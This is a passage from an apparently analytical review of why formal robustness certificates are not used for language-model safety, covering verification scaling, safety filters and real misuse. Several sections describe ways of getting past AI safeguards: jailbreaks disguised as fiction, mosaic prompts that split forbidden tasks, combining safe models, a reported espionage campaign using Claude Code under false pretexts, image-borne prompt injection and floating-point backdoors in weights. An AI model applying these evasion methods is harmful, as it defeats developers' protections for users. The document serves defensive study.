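*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for mathematical guarantees for AI, but mostly for the system that contains a model. Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 work on adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, are among its co-authors.

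They consider testing inadequate for systems that could do great damage, noting that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release even though OpenAI and outside experts had examined it for months. They also compare AI with bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

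Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

The neural network can remain a black box because the verifier can check its proposals before they are carried out. Some specifications are also easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. An engineer can state that a car must keep a certain distance from every person, even though nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

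They admit that a chatbot's advice is a hard case, because whether it is harmful can depend on very many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Another obstacle is that formal proofs take a lot of specialist labour today, though they expect AI to take over much of that work.

Security researchers apply a similar idea to agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read material from an untrusted source, it must be impossible for that material to trigger an action with harmful side effects. An agent that has opened a stranger's message might still summarise it but could no longer send money. This rule doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it prevents the agent from doing some of the tasks users might want.

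Dalrymple and colleagues list neural network verification among the fields they build on, and they don't reject certificates for neural networks. But their argument suggests that the gap may exist because researchers tried to prove properties of the part of the system that is hardest to specify.

### Tested layers serve well enough

Developers' published reasoning accepts that some attacks will succeed and aims to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

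The case is strongest when an attacker needs help many times, as OpenAI assumes for biological weapons. If a project takes ten harmful requests, and each carries a 20% chance of getting the account banned, only about 11% of accounts would last through all ten (0.8¹⁰), even if the model answered every one. Refusals and filters would reduce the chance of success further.

Developers can also repair a layer after it fails. These repairs can work against attacks in ordinary prose as well as strings of gibberish, and nobody has to define in advance how far an attacker may move from an original prompt.

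This is the reasoning behind the layers, but it isn't a published argument against certificates. OpenAI may have considered proofs and judged them unnecessary, tried them and failed, or never looked into them seriously. The claim that developers find tested layers sufficient is therefore an inference from their decisions to release models with these layers and no known proofs.

Rando and colleagues describe this position critically. They say that companies reduce risk by using complex defences and keeping details secret, and they grant that this has clearly helped to protect users. But they worry that it also stops outsiders from testing the defences properly. Two of them work at Anthropic, but their account is not a statement of the company's reasons.

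### Where the explanations part

The five positions differ on whether proofs can scale to frontier-scale models, whether a certificate can cover real misuse, what trade-offs a guarantee requires, and whether it can apply outside the model.

| Position | Frontier size | Real misuse | Cost | Outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work (Mangal and colleagues) | Perhaps, with networks designed for it | Covers a necessary minimum | No unavoidable loss of accuracy in theory | Certify the model; this may also help to prove the whole system safe |
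| Wrong problem (Rando and colleagues) | Not the main obstacle | Little hope without definitions and limits | Loss of usefulness is hard to measure | Not discussed |
| Misleading certificates (Cullen and colleagues) | Bound propagation struggles; smoothing adapts more easily | Only if the attacker keeps to the assumed limits | Poorly compared; false confidence is a further cost | Use certificates as one part of wider risk management |
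| Proof around the model (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Often unnecessary, since a verifier can check outputs | Yes for narrow tasks; hard for general advice | High at first, lower for each later system | Yes |
| Tested layers (developers) | No published answer | No published answer on certificates | No published answer on certificates | Filters and account controls are already there, without proofs |

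Mangal et al. and Rando et al. agree more about real misuse than their conclusions suggest. Both believe that no formula can capture what a text or picture means, and both treat resistance to small changes in an image as necessary but not sufficient for security. Mangal et al. conclude that researchers should prove the properties they can specify and build on those proofs. Rando et al. think the properties researchers can specify for language models are too far from the real danger to support a defence.

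Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of formal guarantees partly because they consider different ones. Mangal and colleagues are concerned with lost accuracy, while Dalrymple and colleagues consider the labour of writing specifications and proofs, which later systems could reuse. Guarantees for agents often restrict what the agents can do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an agent is easier to secure but less interactive if it must fix its plan before reading outside material. Strict rules about what each tool may do allow firm guarantees, but someone has to write the rules carefully.

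A guarantee can be placed outside the model for only some kinds of harm. A payment system can refuse an agent's request to transfer money even if an attacker has completely fooled the agent. But if the harm is a dangerous recipe that the user reads, a safeguard can check only the text, which again requires a definition of harm.

More than one explanation may be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the main obstacle is unfinished work, developers should start to use certificates as the methods reach larger models. If Rando and colleagues are right, most developers would ignore certificates even if they took little computation. If Cullen and colleagues have found the main obstacle, clearer claims and better software should be enough to bring some certificates into use. If Dalrymple and colleagues are right, proofs should appear first in the permissions and tools around a model,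 and only later, if ever, in the model itself. And if developers find their layers good enough, a serious failure of those layers would probably do more to change their minds than a larger certified radius.

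## Whether proofs can reach models of frontier size

Certificates computed from a network's weights can protect language models only if the methods for computing them work on networks that large. So far they don't, though the best-known theoretical argument against these methods proves less than it seems to.

### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In verification, a solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

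Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, a puzzle might have three yes-or-no unknowns a, b and c, written as 1 or 0, and the rule "a or b or not c". Only the combination a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 breaks this rule. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for every other. A network can have one such neuron for each rule, add up their outputs to count the broken rules, and use a few more neurons to detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Any valid input with a total of zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

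The theorem covers only the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built from puzzles. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow about 10⁹⁰ (2³⁰⁰) on-off combinations, yet the 110-hour search on 41 of these networks made only 1.5 million splits. Katz and colleagues note that solvers for logic problems also perform reasonably in practice despite a terrible worst case.

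Verification is still hard in the worst case with looser bounds. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast verifier can always certify at least a fixed fraction of the true radius, even 1%. But a developer only needs a verifier that works on the network it trains, and certified training takes advantage of this. So these theorems don't settle whether anyone could verify a particular language model.

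### How bounds loosen with depth

The practical trouble with bounds is that they become too loose to prove anything. Each layer can add some slack, and the next layer starts from the widened range. Suppose one layer turns the inputs a and b into their sum and difference:

u = a + b

v = a − b

The next layer computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which are a and b again. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, so do the outputs. But interval bounds place u and v between −2 and 2, and therefore the outputs too. The range has doubled although the two layers together change nothing. After six such pairs, or 12 layers, the range is 64 times too wide. After 48 layers, it is about 17 million times too wide.

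Linear bounds would be exact here because these layers have no activation function. In a real network, the bounds are loose at uncertain neurons, and this looseness can grow in the same way.

### Why attention is harder than ReLU

Language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention that plain ReLU networks lack. In an attention head, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The head scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

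A neuron in a ReLU network multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In an attention head, the query and the key can both depend on what the attacker changes, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose the query is 1 + t and the key is 1 − t, where the attacker chooses t between −0.5 and 0.5. The product is 1 − t², and three ways of finding its range give very different answers:

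| Method | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| One flat plane below the product and one above | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Intervals | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

In 2020, Shi and colleagues introduced the first verifier for transformers, which used flat planes to bound the products of uncertain numbers in attention. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, every attention score is a sum of 64 of these products. The attention head then multiplies uncertain attention weights by uncertain values, which adds more slack to the bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) builds on the work of Shi and colleagues and still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

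Recent work suggests that softmax is the easier part, even though it contains an exponential. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound possible from the ranges of the scores alone. In the worst case, each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, and after some sorting a verifier needs to compare only about as many cases as there are tokens. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on one another and on the values.

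*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) also traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. Exact certification of a single head is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the puzzles above, even with only two tokens, so certifying even a small model can be hard. But the exact worst case for one head is quick to compute if the query is fixed or the attacker can only swap tokens from a list.

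A verifier's bounds also become looser when it ignores constraints between the values it is bounding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights, which range from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Based on these ranges alone, the first two weights could tie at 0.5. But the three weights must add up to 1, and the first and third total at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always the largest.

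Most verifiers bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, even though there may be no single input that causes all of them. Ataei's method bounds the parts of an attention head together. On every head in the smallest GPT-2, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and its tuned version α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When the attacker can make only small changes, halving their maximum size cuts the method's error to roughly a quarter. These tests covered one head at a time, and the attacker changed the numbers entering the head, not the prompt.

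### The sizes so far

The number of parameters in a model, most of which are weights, gives a rough idea of how much further verification must scale. This section uses Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, as an example of a frontier-size model.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules for the advice given to aircraft |
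| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel |
| VGGNet-16 in VNN-COMP 2026 | 138 million | same label after changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values |
| GPT-2 small (Zhang and colleagues) | 124 million | properties of the whole model, with an estimated error term |
| GPT-2 medium (Zhang and colleagues) | 355 million | which token an attention head weights most |
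| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | included for size only |

The field has made progress since 2020, when Shi and colleagues verified transformers with at most three layers. But Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of verification difficulty, which also depends on how much of the input the attacker may change. The VGGNet-16 tests in Ladner and colleagues' report include changes to a single pixel, which probably leave most of the network's neurons in one state. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if the attacker may alter every input value.

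The GPT-2 results are also weaker than they appear in the table. Tracking every operation through all the layers produced too many terms, so Zhang and colleagues approximated the whole stack of layers with one linear formula around the original input. A strict proof requires a bound on that formula's error everywhere in the ball. Their bound is loose, so in the end-to-end tests they instead estimated the error from samples and doubled it as a safety margin. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence but not proof.

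The attacker in these tests could change each number in a token's embedding by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No text except the original prompt lies within that range, so the certificate doesn't rule out any jailbreak that a user could type. On GPT-2 medium, their method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed in 90.9%.

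Computer memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for bound propagation must keep a network's weights and the matrices for the bounds on a single graphics processor. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to divide this work among several processors. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

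Researchers have certified larger networks by designing them for certification. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that the most recent work on Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with a billion parameters. This supports Mangal and colleagues' hope that the right design can overcome the problem of size, but it doesn't help with existing language models, because their attention has no Lipschitz constant.

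### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier with no information about a network's purpose has to bound every operation. Someone who understands how the network works might be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned. Their networks were tiny transformers that output the largest number in a short list.

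The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. The result is exact, but each extra place multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof uses the network's method, which is to give the largest number the most attention and copy it to the output. A program can calculate from the weights how strongly the attention favours one number over another. It has to check only 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the results combine into a lower bound on accuracy for all lists. The bound is looser because the program has to assume the worst case for everything it hasn't checked.

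Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that fitted no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for this part, and the resulting errors add up, much as slack does in bound propagation.

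*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes turning explanations of parts of a transformer into claims that an automatic solver can check. The claims cover a single task with a finite set of inputs. A general-purpose language model has no such set, and nobody has a complete account of how one works.

Current explanations of larger models may also be too fragile to support a proof. Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of the model, then label its features with human concepts such as "pathogen". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words in sentences with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. For one type of imitation network on GPT-2, an average of at most 37% of the features in the two lists combined appeared in both.

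They also used verification to bound the difference between the imitation and the model, but only one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. For each layer, they defined a region containing the values that altered sentences produced there. Special training reduced the proven bound by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 features provably stayed active.

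Part of the trouble may be the model itself. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the synonym tests, and no verifier can prove that a prediction is stable when it isn't.

### Smoothing avoids the size limit but has its own

Randomized smoothing and erase-and-check use only a model's answers, so a larger model requires more computation per run but doesn't change the proof. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only smoothing methods work on full-size ImageNet. Linear bounds work on a version with small images, and exact methods work only on CIFAR-10 or simpler images. Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has never published.

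A developer could also certify a small safety filter instead of the main model. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues used with erase-and-check, has about 66 million parameters, roughly half as many as GPT-2 small. Size therefore explains why developers have no weight-based proofs for frontier models, but not why they publish no certificates at all.

What limits smoothing is the number of input values. Because an attacker can spread a change over all d of them, an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.64, the guaranteed change per value is:

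| Image | Input values | Certified change, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Small greyscale digit | 784 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.42 |

A different kind of noise would not help much. In 2020, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that for a wide range of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Greg Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit that year for any smoothing method that uses only the labels of the noisy copies. A method that used more information about the network might avoid this limit.

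These theorems would matter for a defence that added noise to embeddings. In GPT-2 small, each token's embedding has 768 values, so a 100-token prompt has 76,800, and the ℓ∞ radius would be about 277 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius. The theorems do not directly limit certificates that count changed tokens. Those are limited by the number of tokens an attacker controls, however large the model is.

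### Whether a proof holds for the running system

Most proofs computed from a network's weights apply to a version of the network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 because rounding removes the 1, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that divide a sum among many units may add the numbers in a different order each time.

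*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack on verifiers that exploits differences in floating-point arithmetic. A neuron can compute a sum that comes out as 0 on one machine and 1 on another, depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and later layers can use the difference to switch the network's behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that do this, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Verifying with exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the running system doesn't use it. Interval bounds can be valid if the order of every operation is known, but that order is often unpredictable.

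This attack requires control over the weights. It is a danger to a company that downloads a model from someone it doesn't trust, but a user who only writes prompts can't plant a switch.

Murray searched for false certificates caused by rounding in three normally trained image classifiers and found them only for changes of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use, the search found none among the test images. Murray then added a large constant to one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. The two almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the search found false certificates for 24 of them. Murray also altered a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 7.9% of its certificates were false.

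Murray's new certifier removes the problem by adding an allowance for rounding. The older check requires a margin greater than Kε, the Lipschitz constant times the attacker's budget. The new certifier raises this threshold to Kε + D, where D is a proven limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball. It rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, and took only milliseconds per image.

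Rounding is therefore a solvable problem for small image classifiers, but Murray's theory covers only simple networks with activations such as ReLU and excludes smooth functions, which transformers use. Language models also often run with less precise 16-bit numbers. When Murray ran the image classifiers at that precision, false certificates appeared at changes of about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. Erase-and-check and token masking mostly avoid the rounding problem because they rely on the running system's answers.

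### Where verification has found users

Companies have taken an interest in weight-based verification where networks are small and engineers can describe the inputs in physical terms. Distances, angles and speeds have known limits, so a property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks can cover every situation in which the other aircraft is within a certain range, rather than only inputs close to one example.

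Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the VNN-COMP benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. Its networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs from sensors. The company wants to know whether a prediction stays stable when up to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and whether it moves in the right direction as a reading rises or falls. These properties matter to the company because aviation authorities require strong evidence before they approve a safety-critical function.

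Neural network verification is still some way from routine use in aviation. The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype, and Collins describes its benchmark as a realistic case for future aircraft systems. But aviation engineers can write down the property they want to verify, and a regulator may ask them for evidence. Chatbot makers have no agreed formula for harm, and their models don't take a short list of physical inputs.

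### A test of the scale explanation

A better test than certifying another model with a large parameter count would be to train the same transformer design at several sizes, up to several billion parameters, and compare accuracy under attack with certified accuracy at each size. The certificates would have to be strict, with no error terms estimated from samples, and hold for the arithmetic the running system uses. They would also have to cover real changes to the text, such as the addition of any 20 tokens.

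If the gap stayed small as the models grew, size would no longer be a good reason for the absence of weight-based proofs. If it widened with each increase in size, despite certified training and a design made for verification, Mangal and colleagues would seem to have much less reason to hope for such proofs at frontier size.

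## Whether a certificate covers real misuse

Even a verifier that worked on models of any size would rule out only the attacks inside the set it checks. That set is usually a norm ball, so a certificate's value against misuse depends on how many real attacks fall inside one.

### Which attackers are limited to small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers could make only changes too small for a person to detect. They found none. They did find attackers with other limits:

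| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | none found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | a disguise that gets a banned person past a face recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | spam, or malware that still works |
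| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Norm balls describe undetectable changes better than they describe other kinds of change, but they describe even those poorly. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most photographs it is a large change in every common norm. Well over fifty papers on defences have nevertheless assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may move it only a short distance.

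People who pirate a boxing match don't need to hide their changes to the picture, because their viewers will tolerate a cropped frame or a wide border. Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

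An attacker may succeed without altering any input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This is easier when a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as certified training did in the measurements by Mao and colleagues. Safety filters have the same weakness, since an attacker could look for a harmful request that the filter misses instead of disguising one that it recognises.

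Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much ordinary errors matter. He argued that an error is more dangerous if attackers can find it easily and repeat it on other models, however rare it is among normal inputs. Developers should therefore estimate how often they will face an attacker and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison of image classifiers, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. This threshold would be lower for a safety filter if a missed attack did much more damage than a false alarm.

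Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks outside the ball. They took the best defence for handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken as long as each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the background pixels freely but left the digit legible, the network failed every time. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. This network had no certificate, but a certificate for the same ball would not have covered these pictures.

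### What attackers of deployed systems do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures of deployed AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. A cybersecurity company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

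The phishing data include only pages that left the detector uncertain, so they could be missing well-made adversarial examples that got a confident wrong label and never reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Attackers of deployed systems also face much more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block attacks at scale, such as mass attempts to probe the system, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Attackers often get no immediate response showing which layer stopped them.

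Skill and time matter as well as computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is a weaker argument against certificates than its title suggests, because a certificate covers every input in the ball, however the attacker finds it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. The stronger evidence against certificates in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is that most of the difficult phishing pages were new to the detector, so they were probably not slightly altered copies of pages it knew. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based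 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

Language models are easier to probe than a hidden spam detector, since anyone can type a prompt and read the answer, but the most effective attacks on them also go far beyond small edits. In an earlier version of their argument, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that people still find worse failures by hand than automated searches do. Of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues compare, 23 work on the whole prompt, eight on individual tokens, and three on both.

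### From a changed label to a harmful answer

A certificate for an image classifier rules out a changed label near a given picture. For a language model M, the forbidden event is a harmful answer to any prompt. If H(y) is 1 when an answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, the developer wants

H(M(x)) = 0 for every prompt x.

This condition has no starting point or ε, and nobody has a formula for H. Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak in almost the same way. The attacker transforms a refused request into another prompt, with no limit on the transformation, and a judge decides whether the answer fulfils the original request.

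A safety filter seems to restore the older problem, because it gives each prompt a label. Researchers can then take a known harmful request and certify the filter in a ball around it. The following example, which counts each word as one token, shows what such a certificate covers:

| Request | Words replaced | Harmful? | Inside a radius of two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give me step by step instructions for making a banned weapon at home | 0 | yes | yes |
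| Show me step by step directions for making a banned weapon at home | 2 | yes | yes |
| Give me step by step instructions for making a wooden table at home | 2 | no | yes |
| Write a scene where an expert teaches apprentices to build the forbidden device | 13 | yes | no |

Suppose the filter labels the original request harmful and has a certificate with a radius of two replaced words. The filter is then certain to block the version with "Show" and "directions", but also the request for a wooden table, because that is equally close to the original. The story has a different word in every position, so the certificate does not cover it.

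A larger radius cannot fix this, because the number of replaced words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. The radius would have to be 13 to include the story, and a ball of that size contains every possible 13-word text, so a filter with that certificate would have to block them all.

The filter may still classify the story as harmful, especially if its training data included requests disguised as fiction. A developer could also add the story to the test set and certify a ball around it. Certificates for thousands of starting prompts would cover thousands of small regions, but an attacker needs only one harmful wording outside all of them that the filter misses.

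### Harm without an altered prompt

Some misuse involves no disguised request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user divides a forbidden task into permissible questions and then combines the answers. A filter that checks each exchange separately can label every one correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

Certificates don't help in this case, because none of the labels is wrong. Every question can have a valid certificate for the label "harmless". The harm comes from the combination of questions, which the filter never checks. A certificate for multi-turn conversations like the one by Liu and colleagues doesn't solve the problem either, since it limits how far each message may differ from a reference message.

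An attacker can also spread the work over several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The attacker uses the capable model for the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one for the easy parts that the capable model would refuse. The capable model's developer would not see the parts sent to the weaker model, even if it could check all of the capable model's conversations together.

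Anthropic described a real case of misuse in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators posed as employees of a security company doing legitimate tests, and split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

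This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can do little to check it. If it is accurate, a certified filter would have made little difference. The operators gave a false reason for the work and kept each step small, so they had no need to get a blocked prompt past the filter by changing a few words. A developer has to look at the pattern of activity across an account to detect this kind of misuse.

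### Certificates on wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues present two theorems about the limits of certificates. The first is that an incorrect label can have a certificate just as a correct one can, so a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the input. How much this matters for a safety filter depends on when the developer uses the certificate.

In a test before release, the developer knows which prompts are harmful. Certified accuracy counts only prompts that the filter labels correctly, so the theorem is a weak objection there. But the test doesn't show how the filter will treat prompts unlike those in the test set.

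In live use, nobody knows a prompt's true label. If the filter labels a prompt harmful, the system blocks it with or without a certificate. A certificate for the label "harmless" shows only that the prompt is not a lightly edited copy of one the filter would have blocked. Suppose the filter mistakes the story in the example for innocent fiction. If no edit of up to two words would make the filter block it, the story gets the same certificate as a request for a poem.

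Cullen and colleagues would act only when a certificate is missing, which would raise many false alarms for text. The requests for a weapon and for a wooden table differ by two words, so a filter that labels both correctly cannot certify either at a radius of two words. A system that refused all uncertified prompts would refuse to help with the table.

### Certificates for the wrong kind of change

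The other theorem concerns an attacker who measures distance differently from the certificate. Suppose a certificate has radius r in the ℓp norm, and each input has d values. For an attacker limited in the ℓq norm, the certificate guarantees protection only up to a distance of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

A certificate that covers changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel in a small image of a digit does not cover a change of 0.11 to a single pixel. It therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, although it also covers some images much further away.

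This formula does not apply directly to filters that count tokens, but they have the same problem more severely. If a user puts "Please" in front of the weapon request, every word moves one place to the right, so all 13 words have changed when compared position by position. A certificate for two replaced words therefore does not cover one added word, even though the addition does not change the meaning.

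Cullen and colleagues suggest developing certificates for other measures, such as edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements. A developer could also combine existing methods. Suppose a filter is certified to recognise the weapon request with up to two words replaced, and erase-and-check runs this filter on 21 versions of each input. If an attacker replaces two words and appends 20 more, one of the versions is the request with only the two replacements. The filter is certain to recognise that version, so the input is blocked.

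The mismatch between measures is therefore less serious for a safety filter than wrong labels. A developer can list and cover more kinds of edit, but not every way to express a request.

### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues would still count robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. This is convincing for pictures, because shifting each pixel by two brightness steps does not turn a cat into a dog. A classifier that changes its label after such a shift must be wrong about one of the two pictures.

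The argument needs a correction for text, because a good filter should label the weapon request and the table request differently even though they are only two words apart. Mangal and colleagues' theorem, which derives a guarantee from certified accuracy, assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. For this pair, the assumption holds only if ε is at most one word.

A narrower requirement would have the filter keep its label for nearby requests that are still harmful. The synonym lists of Robin Jia and colleagues come close to this, since such a list might include "Show" for "Give" but not "table" for "weapon". Erase-and-check also fits fairly well, because adding gibberish after a harmful request usually leaves the request intact. But a moderator might paste in the weapon request and add "Should a chatbot answer this?", and erase-and-check would block that too.

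Within these limits, a certificate is a useful test of quality. If a filter misses a harmful request after someone replaces one word with a synonym, a developer should know this before release. The evidence conflicts on whether passing the test also helps against other attacks. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that training for robustness in a norm ball can improve robustness to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite work in which this robustness did not carry over, and they found the same in their own experiment with the digits.

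If Mangal and colleagues are right that no general rule can define when two inputs mean the same thing, no certificate will cover all paraphrases of a request. Researchers could still study jailbreaks under rules as simple as a norm ball, such as the limits Rando and colleagues mention, which restrict an attack to a prefix of fixed length or a bounded number of changes in a sentence. The field has mostly avoided such limits, and Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view of why: the problem looks harder than it did for images because researchers are now studying real attacks instead of a simplified problem.

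### Images as inputs to language models

Many language models also accept images, which restores some of the conditions that certified robustness was first developed for. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts and use the gradient to find which changes help the attack. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients are less useful for text because tokens can't be changed gradually.

Whether a norm ball describes an attacker's changes realistically depends on who supplies the picture. A user who wants a forbidden answer can upload anything, including a photograph of a typed request, and has no reason to keep the change small. An attacker who hides instructions in a picture on a web page, for someone else's agent to read, has good reason to keep the page's owner from noticing. This case is one of the closest matches to the threat model most certificates assume, but the attacker could often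 design a new, ordinary-looking picture instead of slightly altering an existing one.

Such a certificate would also need a suitable decision to protect. Requiring a model's answer to stay the same word for word would be too strict, because many answers can be equally good. An agent's next action is easier to certify. If the agent can summarise a page, ask the user a question or send an email, these three actions work like a classifier's labels. A certificate could then show that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel makes the agent send an email, although the size limits of existing methods would still apply.

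### What a definition of harm would have to achieve

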